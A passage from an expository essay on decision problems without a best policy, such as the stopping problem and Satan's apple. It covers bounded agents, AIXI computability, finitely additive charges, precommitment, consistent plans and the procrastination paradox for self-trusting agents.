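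An agent with the option of thinking for another hour may choose it every time if it always expects to come up with a larger N next time. Armstrong notes that an agent that reviews its position every second will nearly always find it best to keep thinking. The agent is then in the same position as one with a moving horizon, unless it considers that it may never finish when it estimates the value of further thinking.

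Armstrong also makes the stronger claim that one of the policies a limited agent could carry out gives the most utility. Whether this is true depends on the kind of limit. In the stopping problem, a deterministic agent with s possible internal states, counting everything it can remember, must stop by step s if it stops at all. If it waits in all s states, it must return to one of them and repeat the same cycle forever. Its best policy is therefore to use its memory as a counter and stop at step s. Ten bits of memory give 1,024 states and a utility of about 0.999, and twenty bits give about a million states and a utility of about 0.999999.

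Armstrong instead relates the limit to the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how long a Turing machine of a given size can run before it halts. These numbers apply to an agent whose program is limited in length but which has unlimited memory. There are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs of at most L bits, so one of them waits longest before stopping, and that program is best in the stopping problem. Even a Turing machine with only five states and two symbols can run for 47,176,870 steps and then halt. No program can compute the Busy Beaver numbers in general, so there is no general method for finding the best policy of a given length. For an agent with a fixed memory, the relevant number is just its number of states.

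Armstrong's statement that random components in the agent change nothing is right for the finite list of decisions considered in an hour, but wrong for the claim about all the policies an agent could carry out. An agent that stops with the same probability p at every step needs no memory, and its expected utility approaches 1 as p shrinks. If p can be any number between 0 and 1, even an agent with a single internal state has infinitely many policies and no best one.

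Restoring the guarantee also requires limiting the probabilities the agent can use, for example by giving it only a fair coin. An agent with ten internal states and a coin has finitely many policies, so one of them is best. It can do much better than a deterministic agent of the same size, which has to stop by step 10 and gets a utility of at most 0.9. If the agent with the coin tosses it at every step and stops after ten heads in a row, it waits about 2,000 steps on average and has an expected utility of about 0.998. Armstrong mentions that probabilistic strategies may improve an agent's performance.

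On this view the right answer differs from agent to agent, and Armstrong accepts that some agents do better than others. In the game with Heaven and Hell, an agent with slightly more memory can gain an enormous number of extra days. Bounded utility makes such differences much easier to accept, because when utility can't exceed 1, no agent can beat one that gets 0.999 by more than 0.001.

A reader of Armstrong's post objected that limits on storage or computing power only avoid the real problem. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post about bounded utility functions, expresses a similar doubt. It grants that we only ever make finitely many choices, but finds it surprising that rationality should depend on this. A being that could carry out infinitely many policies would still have no best one, as Armstrong concedes for God and for anything else that can perform computations beyond the reach of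 a Turing machine. His argument explains what an agent of a known size should do in the stopping problem, but not what the theory should say about an agent without such limits, such as AIXI.

### Best policies that no program can find

Armstrong compares the situation to AIXI. Computable agents can only approximate AIXI, and for each one, another computable agent approximates AIXI better. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how uncomputable AIXI is. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and observations, and weights on future rewards that have a finite sum. Under these conditions, the compactness argument guarantees that a best policy exists, so they could ask how hard it is to find.

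On Leike and Hutter's scale, a policy is computable if a program can work out each of its actions and halt. It is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses at each action that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. They think any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it and it cannot guide practical research.

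| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Not computable | Limit computable, but not computable |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| AIXI with discounting, recursive definition | Not computable | Limit computable, but not computable |

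(The negative results for AIXI hold for a particular choice of the universal Turing machine that determines the weights of the environments.)

Ties account for part of the difference between the columns. Suppose a program can calculate the values of two actions to any accuracy. It will eventually find out which value is higher if they differ, but it can never confirm that they are equal, because one might still be higher by less than the remaining error. An agent that tolerates a small loss avoids this problem, since it can stop calculating once the remaining error is small and choose either action.

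The original definition of AIXI's value function causes a separate difficulty because it conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a recursive definition, which calculates the value at each step from the value at the next. With this change, an ε-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit computable.

A deadline helps little here, as the row for a finite lifetime shows. AIXI then has finitely many policies, one of which is best, but no program can find even an ε-optimal one because the weights of the environments are uncomputable. In the stopping problem, by contrast, the value of each policy is easy to calculate, yet none is best. Restricting an agent to policies it can compute is therefore sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a best policy exists. The set of computable policies is still infinite, and as we saw with the supremum rule, an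 agent that considers only these can end up following an uncomputable one.

### Why ordinary randomisation falls short

The opposite remedy is to add policies. Adding randomised policies, the obvious candidates, does not help, because the earlier formula for their expected utility always gives a value below 1.

That argument assumed that if the agent is certain to stop, the probabilities of stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, and so cannot all be 0. One can drop this assumption, which is an instance of countable additivity, the requirement that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events equal the sum of their probabilities.

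Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage and Lester Dubins argued for a weaker requirement, finite additivity, which imposes this condition only on finitely many events at a time. Probabilities that satisfy it are called charges. Under a charge, infinitely many events can each have probability 0 even though one of them is certain to happen. Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017), in *Zero-sum games with charges*, note that charges can exactly solve problems that ordinary randomisation solves only approximately.

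### A charge over stopping times

Flesch and colleagues used diffuse charges to weigh time steps, but an agent can also use one to choose a time step. Suppose that before step 1 the agent draws a stopping time from a diffuse charge. Every finite set of stopping times has probability 0, so for any N, the stopping time is later than N with probability 1, and the utility is then more than 1 − 1/N. The expected utility is therefore at least 1 − 1/N for every N, and since it cannot exceed 1, it is exactly 1.

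The calculation uses the standard definition of expected utility for charges. If utility takes only finitely many values, expected utility is the usual weighted average. For any other bounded utility function, it is the supremum of the averages of all functions that take finitely many values and never exceed the utility function. One such function here is 0 up to step N and 1 − 1/N afterwards, and its average is 0 · 0 + 1 · (1 − 1/N) = 1 − 1/N.

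One can think of a diffuse charge as the limit of a fair lottery over the first N steps as N grows. The lottery's expected utility is about 0.948 for N = 100 and about 0.99999 for N = 1,000,000, while the probability of each particular step falls to 0. No ordinary probability distribution can be the limit, because if every step had probability 0, the total would be 0 rather than 1. A diffuse charge can give every step probability 0 and still have a total of 1, so it supplies the limit that was missing from the number-naming game without any drop in utility.

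The same construction works for any set of policies with bounded utility. If the expected utilities of a sequence of policies approach the supremum, then drawing one of those policies from a diffuse charge has expected utility equal to the supremum. In *Finitely additive behavioral strategies*, Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2024) apply this construction to a game in which the player names a number n and receives n/(n + 1). They conclude that drawing the number from a diffuse charge is optimal, although no ordinary randomised strategy is.

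Nobody can build a device that makes such a draw, or even write down a diffuse charge that covers all sets of whole numbers. The proof that such charges exist uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without constructing them. A finite machine also could not use the result of a draw, since with probability 1 the number is too large for its memory. These limits don't matter to someone asking about an ideal agent, but charges also have stranger consequences for how that agent compares its options.

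If a number n is drawn from a diffuse charge, a prize worth 1 − 1/n and a prize worth 1 − 1/(2n) both have an expected utility of 1, even though the second is worth more whatever n is. Seidenfeld (2023), in *Some Finitely Additive Probabilities and Decisions*, a talk on joint work with Mark Schervish, Jay Kadane and Rafael Stern, constructs a mixture of this kind from constant rewards between 0 and 1. He observes that it can violate simple dominance, the principle that an option with a better result in every case is the better option. In the stopping problem, the draw has the same expected utility as a guaranteed utility of 1, although it is certain to give less. The agent reaches the supremum because this way of averaging does not distinguish always getting a little less than 1 from getting 1.

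The difficulty is worse in a game due to Abraham Wald. Two players each name a whole number, and player 1 wins if its number is at least as large as player 2's. Suppose both draw from diffuse charges. Given any number that one player might have drawn, the other player's number is larger with probability 1. Player 1's chance of winning is therefore 1 if one averages over player 1's draw first, and 0 if one averages over player 2's first. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies*, trace this to what de Finetti called non-conglomerability, which means that the probability of an event can lie outside the range of its probabilities given each possible case.

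*Zero-sum games with charges* surveys several ways to settle the order of averaging. It reports that David Heath and William Sudderth (1972) fixed one order, while Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) allowed weighted averages of the two. Weighting both orders equally gives each player a 1/2 chance of winning Wald's game. But the players' strategies do not determine this weighting, so it is a convention added to the charges.

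### Carrying out the draw step by step

The agent chooses once in the number-naming game but must act at every step in the stopping problem, which matters if it randomises as it goes along. Under the diffuse charge, the probability of stopping at step 1 is 0, so the agent waits. The probability of stopping at step 2, given that it has waited once, is 0 divided by 1, which is again 0, and the same holds at every later step. An agent that tries to follow the charge by using the right probability at each step is therefore certain to wait every time, and receives 0.

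With ordinary probabilities this cannot happen. A general version of Kuhn's theorem states that, under fairly weak conditions, an agent can replace any random choice among whole plans with random choices at each step that have the same effect. *On the equivalence of mixed and behavior strategies* (2019) examines how much of the theorem holds for charges. With finitely many actions, the equivalence still holds under Dubins and Savage's approach, but it fails under any extension of that approach that also considers every individual infinite course of events.

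The stopping problem shows how both results can be true. For every N, an agent that draws its stopping time from the charge has probability 0 of having stopped by step N, and so does an agent that always waits. Everything observable by any given step therefore has the same probability for both agents. But the history in which the agent never stops has probability 0 under the draw. For an agent that chooses step by step, Flesch and colleagues calculate the probability of such a history by multiplying the probabilities at each step. Here each of those probabilities is 1, so the product is also 1.

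If one declines to give single infinite histories a probability, always waiting has no definite expected utility in the stopping problem. Flesch and colleagues prove that if one assigns probabilities only to events that every possible history settles after finitely many steps, all step-by-step strategies have a definite expected utility if and only if utility is continuous. In the stopping problem, these probabilities give an agent that always waits no chance of stopping by any given step, but they leave open whether it waits forever or eventually stops. Its expected utility could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, whereas it is 0 once the history of endless waiting has its own probability.

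Allowing charges at each step would not help either, because the agent has only two actions, and a charge on a set of two actions is an ordinary probability. Charges add something only when the agent has infinitely many actions, as in the theory Sudderth develops in *Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming* (2016), where many of the usual results carry over with simpler proofs.

The agent could still draw a number before step 1, write it down and wait until that step. Flesch and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which the player names n and must then repeat it n times to receive n/(n + 1). Drawing n from a diffuse charge and repeating it is optimal there. But suppose the agent in the stopping problem has drawn n and may draw again. Keeping n is worth 1 − 1/n and a new draw is worth 1, so the agent prefers to draw again, whatever n is. If it can always do so before acting, it keeps drawing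 forever. The charge helps only an agent that will keep the number it has drawn, and such an agent could instead choose step 1,001 without drawing and be certain of more than 0.999.

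## Adopting a near-best plan and keeping to it

An agent that can pick a step in advance and wait for it only has to accept slightly less than the supremum of expected utility. Its utility function and set of policies can stay the same.

When utility is bounded, an ε-optimal policy exists for every ε above 0. Let S be the supremum of the policies' expected utilities. Since S is the smallest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds, some policy has an expected utility above S − ε, and that policy is ε-optimal. This holds without assumptions about continuity, compactness or the number of actions. The bound on utility matters only because it makes S finite. If stopping at step n gave a utility of n, the supremum would be infinite, and no fixed stopping step would come within a finite distance of it.

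Mennen suggested that readers who reject the continuity condition use such a policy. At step 1 the agent picks an extremely small ε and any ε-optimal policy, then follows that policy forever, giving up less than ε of expected utility. With ε = 0.01, it could pick "stop at step n" for any n from 101 on, or the randomised policy of stopping with probability 0.001 at every step, which has an expected utility of about 0.993. Nothing in the problem favours one ε over a smaller one, but each choice guarantees a definite result.

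### Why the agent must not choose afresh at every step

The proposal relies on the agent choosing only once. Suppose it instead picks an ε-optimal policy again at every step. At step k, it can plan to wait 100 more times and then stop, which is worth 1 − 1/(k + 100). If it does this every time, it never stops and gets 0, like the agent with a moving horizon, even though every plan it adopted was worth more than 0.99.

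An agent that replans in this way may also stop, because from step 101 onwards stopping at once is within 0.01 of the supremum too. If from then on it chose at random between stopping now and stopping after 1, 2, … or 100 more waits, its chance of stopping would be 1/101 at every step, so it would almost surely stop eventually. The agent does worse if it tightens its standard over time. If it starts with ε = 0.01 and halves it at every step, stopping at step k always falls short of the supremum by more than the current ε, so the agent is certain to wait forever.

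The replanning agent goes wrong because it discards plans that are still good enough. At step 50, the plan "stop at step 101" is worth exactly as much as it was at step 1.

Keeping to a plan whatever happens can also be a mistake, because an ε-optimal plan may contain absurd instructions for unlikely events. Suppose a lamp lights up at the start with probability 0.005. A plan to stop at step 1,001 if the lamp stays dark, and never to stop if it lights up, has an expected utility of about 0.994, which is within 0.01 of the supremum. But an agent that sees the lamp light up and keeps to the plan gets 0.

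An agent can avoid both mistakes by changing its plan only when the plan has become bad. A plan's shortfall is the attainable value minus the plan's expected utility. The agent starts with a plan whose shortfall is below ε/10 and keeps it unless the shortfall exceeds ε, in which case it switches to another plan with a shortfall below ε/10.

Such an agent almost surely stops switching eventually. While it follows a plan, the expected shortfall never rises, because on average the attainable value cannot rise and the plan's expected utility stays the same. The shortfall starts below ε/10, so the chance that it ever exceeds ε is below 1/10. The agent therefore switches at least n times with a probability below 1/10ⁿ, and switches forever with probability 0. Every switch raises its expected utility, and after every history the agent stays within ε of the attainable value. In the stopping problem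 with ε = 0.01, it could start with "stop at step 1,001" and never have a reason to switch.

When one action is final, the agent can use a simpler rule and stop as soon as stopping now is within ε of the supremum. With ε = 0.01, it stops at step 101 and gets about 0.9901. It does not have to remember a plan. It also cannot keep postponing, because it evaluates only stopping now, whereas the replanning agent evaluated plans that included later actions. But many problems have no final action. Hill's gambler, for example, must keep moving to safer and safer gambles and so needs a schedule for the whole future.

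All these agents have to pass up a gain when they stop. At step 101, the agent knows that waiting once more and then stopping would yield about 0.0001 more than stopping at once.

### Plans that a later self would carry out

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who are free to reconsider a plan will keep to it, even if everything turns out as they expected. Strotz's consumer spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives each future date a weight that depends on how far away it is. If the weights fall at a constant rate, the consumer confirms the original plan at every later date. Otherwise the best plan generally changes as time passes, and a consumer who keeps replanning follows only the start of each plan. In a footnote, Strotz mentions a case close to the stopping problem, in which a miser who gives later dates more weight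 than the present saves for a planned expenditure and continually postpones it.

People who foresee that they will abandon their plans can precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz chose to receive his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though this meant earning less interest. People who cannot precommit can plan consistently, by looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". People rarely precommit, and Strotz thought this was because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and want to keep their options open. An agent in the stopping problem knows everything from the start, so it does not have this reason to avoid precommitting.

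Mennen's proposal is a form of precommitment. It assumes that the agent can bind itself by settling all its later choices at once, so that no later self can revise them. An agent that can't bind itself has to plan consistently.

Strotz's consumer abandons plans because the weights shift, but the agent in the stopping problem has the same preferences at every step. For such an agent, a best policy remains best after every history that it reaches with positive probability. If a better continuation existed after one of these histories, the agent could have raised its expected utility at the outset by planning to switch to it. An agent with constant preferences therefore has a reason to abandon its plan only if the plan was not best to begin with, which is true of every plan in the stopping problem.

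### The stopping problem has no consistent plan

Strotz remarked that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". We can take this literally and treat the agent at each step as a separate self that controls one action and has the same utility function as the others. In a consistent plan, every self's action is best given what the later selves will do.

Suppose that the stopping problem had a consistent plan, possibly one with random choices. Let Vₖ be the plan's expected utility for an agent that has reached step k without stopping. The self at step k + 1 can secure 1 − 1/(k + 1) by stopping at once, and it does what is best, so

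Vₖ₊₁ ≥ 1 − 1/(k + 1) > 1 − 1/k.

The self at step k gets 1 − 1/k if it stops and Vₖ₊₁ if it waits, so waiting is strictly better. The plan must therefore wait at step k with probability 1, because a self has reason to randomise only between equally good actions. This holds for every k, so the plan never stops and every Vₖ is 0. But V₂ is at least 1/2, so there is no consistent plan.

The plan "stop at step 101 and at every later step" fails at step 101, because the self at that step knows that the next self will stop, and so prefers to wait. The plan "stop at step 101 and at no other step" gives that self a reason to stop, because waiting would now lead to 0. This second plan fails at step 102, because it tells an agent that got that far anyway to wait forever, when stopping would give it about 0.9902.

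An agent that follows the second plan never reaches step 102, so the plan passes if we require consistency only at the histories that a plan reaches. So does any other plan to stop at only one step, though stopping only at step 1 passes because it ties with never stopping, which also gives 0. This weaker requirement doesn't help the agent much, because it allows both "stop at step 2", worth 0.5, and "stop at step 1,000,000". The second plan also depends on the self at step 101 believing, strangely, that if it doesn't stop, no later self ever will, although the self at step 102 would have the same reason to stop. Game theorists exclude such plans with Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's strategy to be best at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

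Nearly consistent plans exist. If the agent plans to stop at step 101 and at every later step, no self can gain as much as 0.01 by changing the plan, so selves that ignore gains below 0.01 would carry it out. The result depends on whether the tolerance applies to whole plans or to single steps. If each self instead ignores gains of up to 0.0001 from waiting one more step, the agent would already stop at step 100, where that gain is about 0.000099, and would fall short of the supremum by 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance.

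The agent can also reach a consistent arrangement by leaving every second decision to someone who does not care about the outcome. Suppose the agent decides at odd steps and an indifferent partner at even ones, and that the partner will stop at step 1,000 and at every later even step. The agent then always does best to wait, because the partner will stop at a later step, which is worth more. The partner has no reason to act differently, and the result is worth 0.999. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, describe a similar game in which two players take turns and one of them gets the same payoff whatever happens. That game has infinitely many subgame-perfect equilibria, but it has none if the other player makes all the choices.

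### Continuity at infinity

Game theorists usually avoid these difficulties by assuming that the game is continuous at infinity, a condition from *Subgame-perfect equilibria of finite- and infinite-horizon games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1983). This means that for every ε > 0 there is a step K such that, whenever two courses of play agree up to step K, each player's payoffs from them differ by less than ε. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that in games with finitely many options at each move, this condition is equivalent to continuous utility, as Kőnig's lemma suggests.

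He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine with showing that, under this condition, games with finitely many actions have a subgame-perfect equilibrium even with no last step. If the players are the successive selves of one agent, such an equilibrium is a consistent plan.

One can look for equilibria of this kind by cutting the game off after finitely many steps. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Fudenberg and Levine show that the subgame-perfect equilibria of the infinite game are limits of ε-equilibria of the shortened games as the cut-off moves later and ε shrinks. In the stopping problem with a discount factor of 0.9, planning backwards from a cut-off at step 100 gives the plan "wait at steps 1 to 3, then stop at every step". A cut-off at step 1,000 gives the same plan extended to step 1,000, and the limit is a consistent plan for the infinite problem.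 Without discounting, the plans converge to waiting forever as the cut-off moves later, and waiting forever is not a consistent plan.

For a single agent with continuous utility, a consistent plan is also a best one. Suppose another plan were better by δ after some history. Choose a step K after which nothing can change the utility by more than δ/2, and let the agent follow the better plan up to step K and the consistent plan afterwards. This mixed plan is better than the consistent plan and differs from it only up to step K. At the last step where they differ, the agent loses nothing by switching to the consistent plan's action, because that action is best given what follows. The same is true of the step before, and so on back to the start. The consistent plan is therefore at least as good as the mixed plan, which is a contradiction.

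Without continuity, a consistent plan can be a bad one. Suppose that stopping at step n gives 1/(n + 1) and waiting forever gives 1. The plan "stop at every step" is worth 1/2. It is consistent because a self that waits one step only lowers the payoff, from 1/2 to 1/3, from 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. No self can get the payoff of waiting forever by changing a single action. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger attribute such failures to upward jumps in payoff at a limit, and prove that consistency suffices when payoffs have no such jumps. In the stopping problem, by contrast, a downward jump leaves the agent without any consistent plan. Continuity at infinity rules out both kinds of jump.

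### When the agent distrusts its later selves

So far, every later self has done what is best by its own standards. An agent may instead expect its later selves to make mistakes. In Mennen's earlier example, waiting forever gives 1 and taking a third action before stopping gives −1,000. An agent that trusts itself completely should wait forever, but one that expects it might take the third action by mistake has a reason to stop early.

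Suppose that each time the agent tries to wait, it takes the third action by mistake with probability s. If it always tries to wait, it will almost surely slip at some point and get −1,000, however small s is. At step n, waiting once more before stopping adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to its utility if all goes well, and a slip costs it about 1,001. The agent should therefore stop at the first step n for which

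1/(n(n + 1)) < 1,001 · s, approximately.

For a slip chance of one in a thousand, the right-hand side is 0.001001, so n(n + 1) must exceed about 999. Since 31 · 32 = 992 and 32 · 33 = 1,056, the agent should stop at step 32. The risk of slipping during the first 31 steps lowers its expected utility by 0.031, to about 0.938.

| Chance of a slip at each step | Best step at which to stop | Expected utility |
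|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 0.467 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 | 0.938 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.998 |
| None | Never | 1 |

An agent that allows for a very small risk loses little, but one that ignores the risk and waits forever almost surely gets −1,000. Waiting forever is a consistent plan only for an agent that never slips. If the chance of a slip is one in a million, the plan "stop at every step from 32 on" is consistent, because the gain from waiting keeps shrinking while the risk stays the same.

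In the earlier case, the agent sometimes stopped by accident, which was harmless because it ended the waiting at a high payoff. Here the agent has to follow Strotz's advice and choose its present action "in the light of future disobedience".

### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its later selves too much. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does not press now, its next self will either press the button or have found an argument that some later self will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it may as well wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses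 the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

In Demski's button example, pressing at once is a best policy. Never pressing is not a consistent plan, because any of the agent's successive selves could press and get 1 instead of 0. The agent goes wrong by valuing waiting at 1 because of its next self's judgement. That self relies on the one after it in the same way, and so on without end. These values agree with one another, but they are wrong because no self ever presses the button.

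Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, describe a related circularity in communication protocols. A sender has to get one bit to a receiver over a line that delivers every message after exactly five rounds. A natural instruction is to send the bit unless the sender knows that the receiver will eventually get it. But a sender that is going to send the bit knows that it will arrive, and so should not send it, while a sender that is never going to send the bit should send it. No program can follow this instruction, because the sender would have to send the bit if and only if it never will. A consistent plan for the stopping problem without randomisation would have to meet a similar requirement, that from step 2 on the agent stops if and only if it will not stop later.

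Halpern and Moses propose that the sender ask instead what would happen if it did not send the bit now. This question leads it to send a first message only if it does not assume that it would make up for the omission later. An agent that assumed it would never act if it did not act now would press the button at once. In the stopping problem, however, the same agent would stop by step 2 and get at most 0.5, so the assumption prevents endless delay but forfeits much of the available utility.

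Fallenstein and Soares state the paradox precisely for agents that act on formal proofs. Their agent has a default action, and it receives alternatives from a component that it does not fully trust. It takes an alternative only if the component supplies a valid proof that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. In the button problem, the default is to press. To justify waiting, the agent has to prove that its next self, which works the same way, will do at least as well as it would by pressing. The next self will either press or act on a valid proof that waiting is at least as good. The agent can therefore complete its own proof if it may assume that whatever its next self can prove is true.

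If both selves use the same formal theory, this assumption makes the theory inconsistent. According to Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong theory proves "if there is a proof of this statement, the statement is true", then it also proves the statement. A theory that makes this assumption about all its own proofs therefore proves everything, including contradictions. Standard set theory does not make the assumption, but an agent that reasons in standard set theory cannot justify handing control to a successor that uses the same theory, even when doing so is obviously safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. In the button problem the obstacle protects the agent, which presses the button because it finds no proof that waiting is safe.

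Anyone who removes the obstacle therefore risks bringing back the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox returned in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities in place of proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) also addresses the obstacle. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this. By Fallenstein and Soares's standard, a satisfactory logic must also lead the agent to press the button.

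One way to limit trust is to use a numbered series of theories. Theory 0 is standard set theory, and each later theory adds the assumption that whatever the one before it proves is true. An agent with theory 7 can trust a successor with theory 6, and so on down to theory 0. Such an agent can put off pressing the button at most seven times, but it can also change itself at most seven times, even if the changes are harmless.

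To trust its successors forever, the agent would need an infinite series of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. Yudkowsky (2013) presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if the theories in such a series extend ordinary arithmetic, they all have only nonstandard models. This means that they are true only of number systems that contain the ordinary whole numbers and also numbers larger than all of them. In such a system, "the agent presses the button at step n" can be true for some n even though the agent never presses it at an ordinary step. The agent's theory can therefore be consistent and still be wrong about every step the agent will ever reach.

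The theorem does not rule out more limited trust. Fallenstein and Soares use an infinite series of sound theories, each of which trusts the next only about claims that something holds at every step, where a calculation can check any given step. "The agent never destroys the world" can be such a claim, but "the agent presses the button at some step" is not.

Discounting brings comparisons of expected utility within the scope of this limited trust. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, and let uₜ and dₜ be the expected rewards at step t, between 0 and 1, from the proposed action and from the default. The proposed action is at least as good as the default exactly if, for all T and T′,

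(γ₀u₀ + … + γ_T u_T) + (γ_{T+1} + γ_{T+2} + …) ≥ γ₀d₀ + … + γ_{T′} d_{T′}.

The second bracket is the most that the proposed action could still yield after step T. If the action is worse than the default, the inequality fails for some T and T′, so a finite calculation can show that it is worse. Upper semicontinuity likewise requires that whenever the utility is below a given level, finitely many steps are enough to establish this. The goal of pressing the button at some point does not meet this requirement, because an agent that has waited a million times may still press it at the next step.

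## Whether to judge single acts or whole policies

An agent that keeps to a plan to stop at step 101 of the stopping problem passes up a slightly higher utility at step 102. Stopping looks like a mistake if we judge the rationality of single acts, but if we judge whole policies, it is part of a policy worth about 0.99. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using another example, where the case for judging single acts is stronger.

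### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may take whichever slices she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She keeps her slices either way. She wants above all to stay in Eden, and after that to have as much apple as possible.

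In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) represents these preferences with utilities. Slice 1 is half the apple and has a utility of 1/2, slice 2 is a quarter and has a utility of 1/4, and so on. Expulsion has a utility of −10.

| Slices taken | Utility of the apple | Utility of expulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | about 0.999 | 0 | about 0.999 |
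| All odd-numbered slices | about 0.67 | −10 | about −9.33 |
| All | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Every total lies between −10 and 1, so utility is bounded. The first n slices are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the supremum is 1, but no set of slices reaches it. A finite set always leaves out some slice that would increase Eve's total, and an infinite set is worth at most −9, which is less than taking nothing.

Suppose that Eve could take no more slices after her first refusal, and that only taking every slice led to expulsion. She would then face the stopping problem with different payoffs, getting 1 − 1/2ⁿ if she refused after n slices and −9 if she never refused. In the original version she can refuse one slice and take later ones, which gives Satan an argument. If Eve takes only finitely many of the other slices, slice 37 gives her more apple without getting her expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others,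 she is expelled anyway, and slice 37 still gives her more apple. Taking it is better by 1/2³⁷ whatever else she does, so taking it dominates refusing it. The same is true of every slice, so Eve takes them all and gets −9.

In the stopping problem, waiting does not dominate stopping, because an agent that will never stop later does better to stop now. The agent therefore has to predict its later choices before it can evaluate the present one, which Eve does not have to do.

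### One decision or infinitely many

Suppose first that Eve chooses all her slices in a single decision. Arntzenius and colleagues think that Satan's argument then fails, although a similar argument works when there are finitely many options. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit, and the green trousers go better than any others with every combination of shoes, socks and shirts. If there are finitely many outfits, one of them is best, and it must include the green trousers, since otherwise switching to them would improve it. This argument depends on there being a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of slices. Adding slice 37 improves any finite set that lacks it, but every finite set that contains slice 37 can also be improved, so the possibility of improvement is no reason to rule out only the sets without it. Arntzenius and colleagues advise Eve to take some very large finite number of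 slices.

Now suppose Eve decides about the slices one at a time, faster and faster, so that she gets through them all within an hour. What she should do depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan and on how she expects each choice to influence later ones.

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million slices and no others. She is then as well off as if she had chosen the whole set at once, and only 1/2^1,000,000 short of the supremum. If she cannot bind herself but is confident that taking slice 1 would make her take all the rest, and that refusing it would make her refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. But if she is certain that her present choice has no influence on later ones, Satan's argument is sound at every slice. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every slice and so lose Eden. Resolving to stop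 after a million slices would not help, because she could break that resolution at the next slice and would gain by doing so.

To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisors who want only what is good for her. The advisors sit in separate cubicles, and each decides about one slice. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should advise taking slice 37, and every other advisor should do the same for their own slice. Eve then takes every slice and loses Eden, even though no advisor has made a mistake.

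The advisors' reasoning assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent performs it. If the advisors are alike, advisor 37's refusal would be evidence that the others refuse too, and an evidential decision theorist would count this in favour of refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reason for refusing.

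They conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Eve's values never change, unlike those of Strotz's consumer, but she still needs to bind herself.

This verdict rests on the view that if every choice in a sequence is rational, the sequence as a whole cannot be irrational. Fred's case is harder for this view. He says "0" or "1" at each of infinitely many steps and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time and may say "0" forever. (In Dubins and Savage's terms, his strategy is thrifty but not equalising.) Arntzenius and colleagues reply that if Fred could have resolved at the start to say "1" every time, and this would have made him more likely to win, he was irrational not to do so. If he could not have done this, they say, he did nothing irrational.

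This reply treats settling on a policy as an act to be judged like any other. It works for Fred because he never has a reason to give up his intention. Eve, however, has a reason to give up hers at every slice after the last one she intended to take.

### Plans that keep Eve in Eden

The stopping problem has no consistent plan, but the original version of Satan's apple has several. One is to take every slice, because if Eve will take all the later slices, she does best to take the present one. A better one is to take the first ten slices and refuse the rest, but to take all that remain if she ever takes a slice beyond the tenth. At slice 11, Eve can refuse and keep about 0.999, or take it and end up with −9, so she refuses. If she did take it, each later self would expect the others to take everything and would have no reason to refuse. So every self's action is best given what the later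 ones will do.

The plan works because it makes Eve's later choices depend on her present one, and the assumption of no influence rules out such dependence. But the threat that she will go on to the end if she takes slice 11 is not very credible. After taking it, she could adopt a similar plan to stop after slice 20, which would be much better for all her later selves than going on to the end. If she expects to do that, taking slice 11 no longer looks dangerous.

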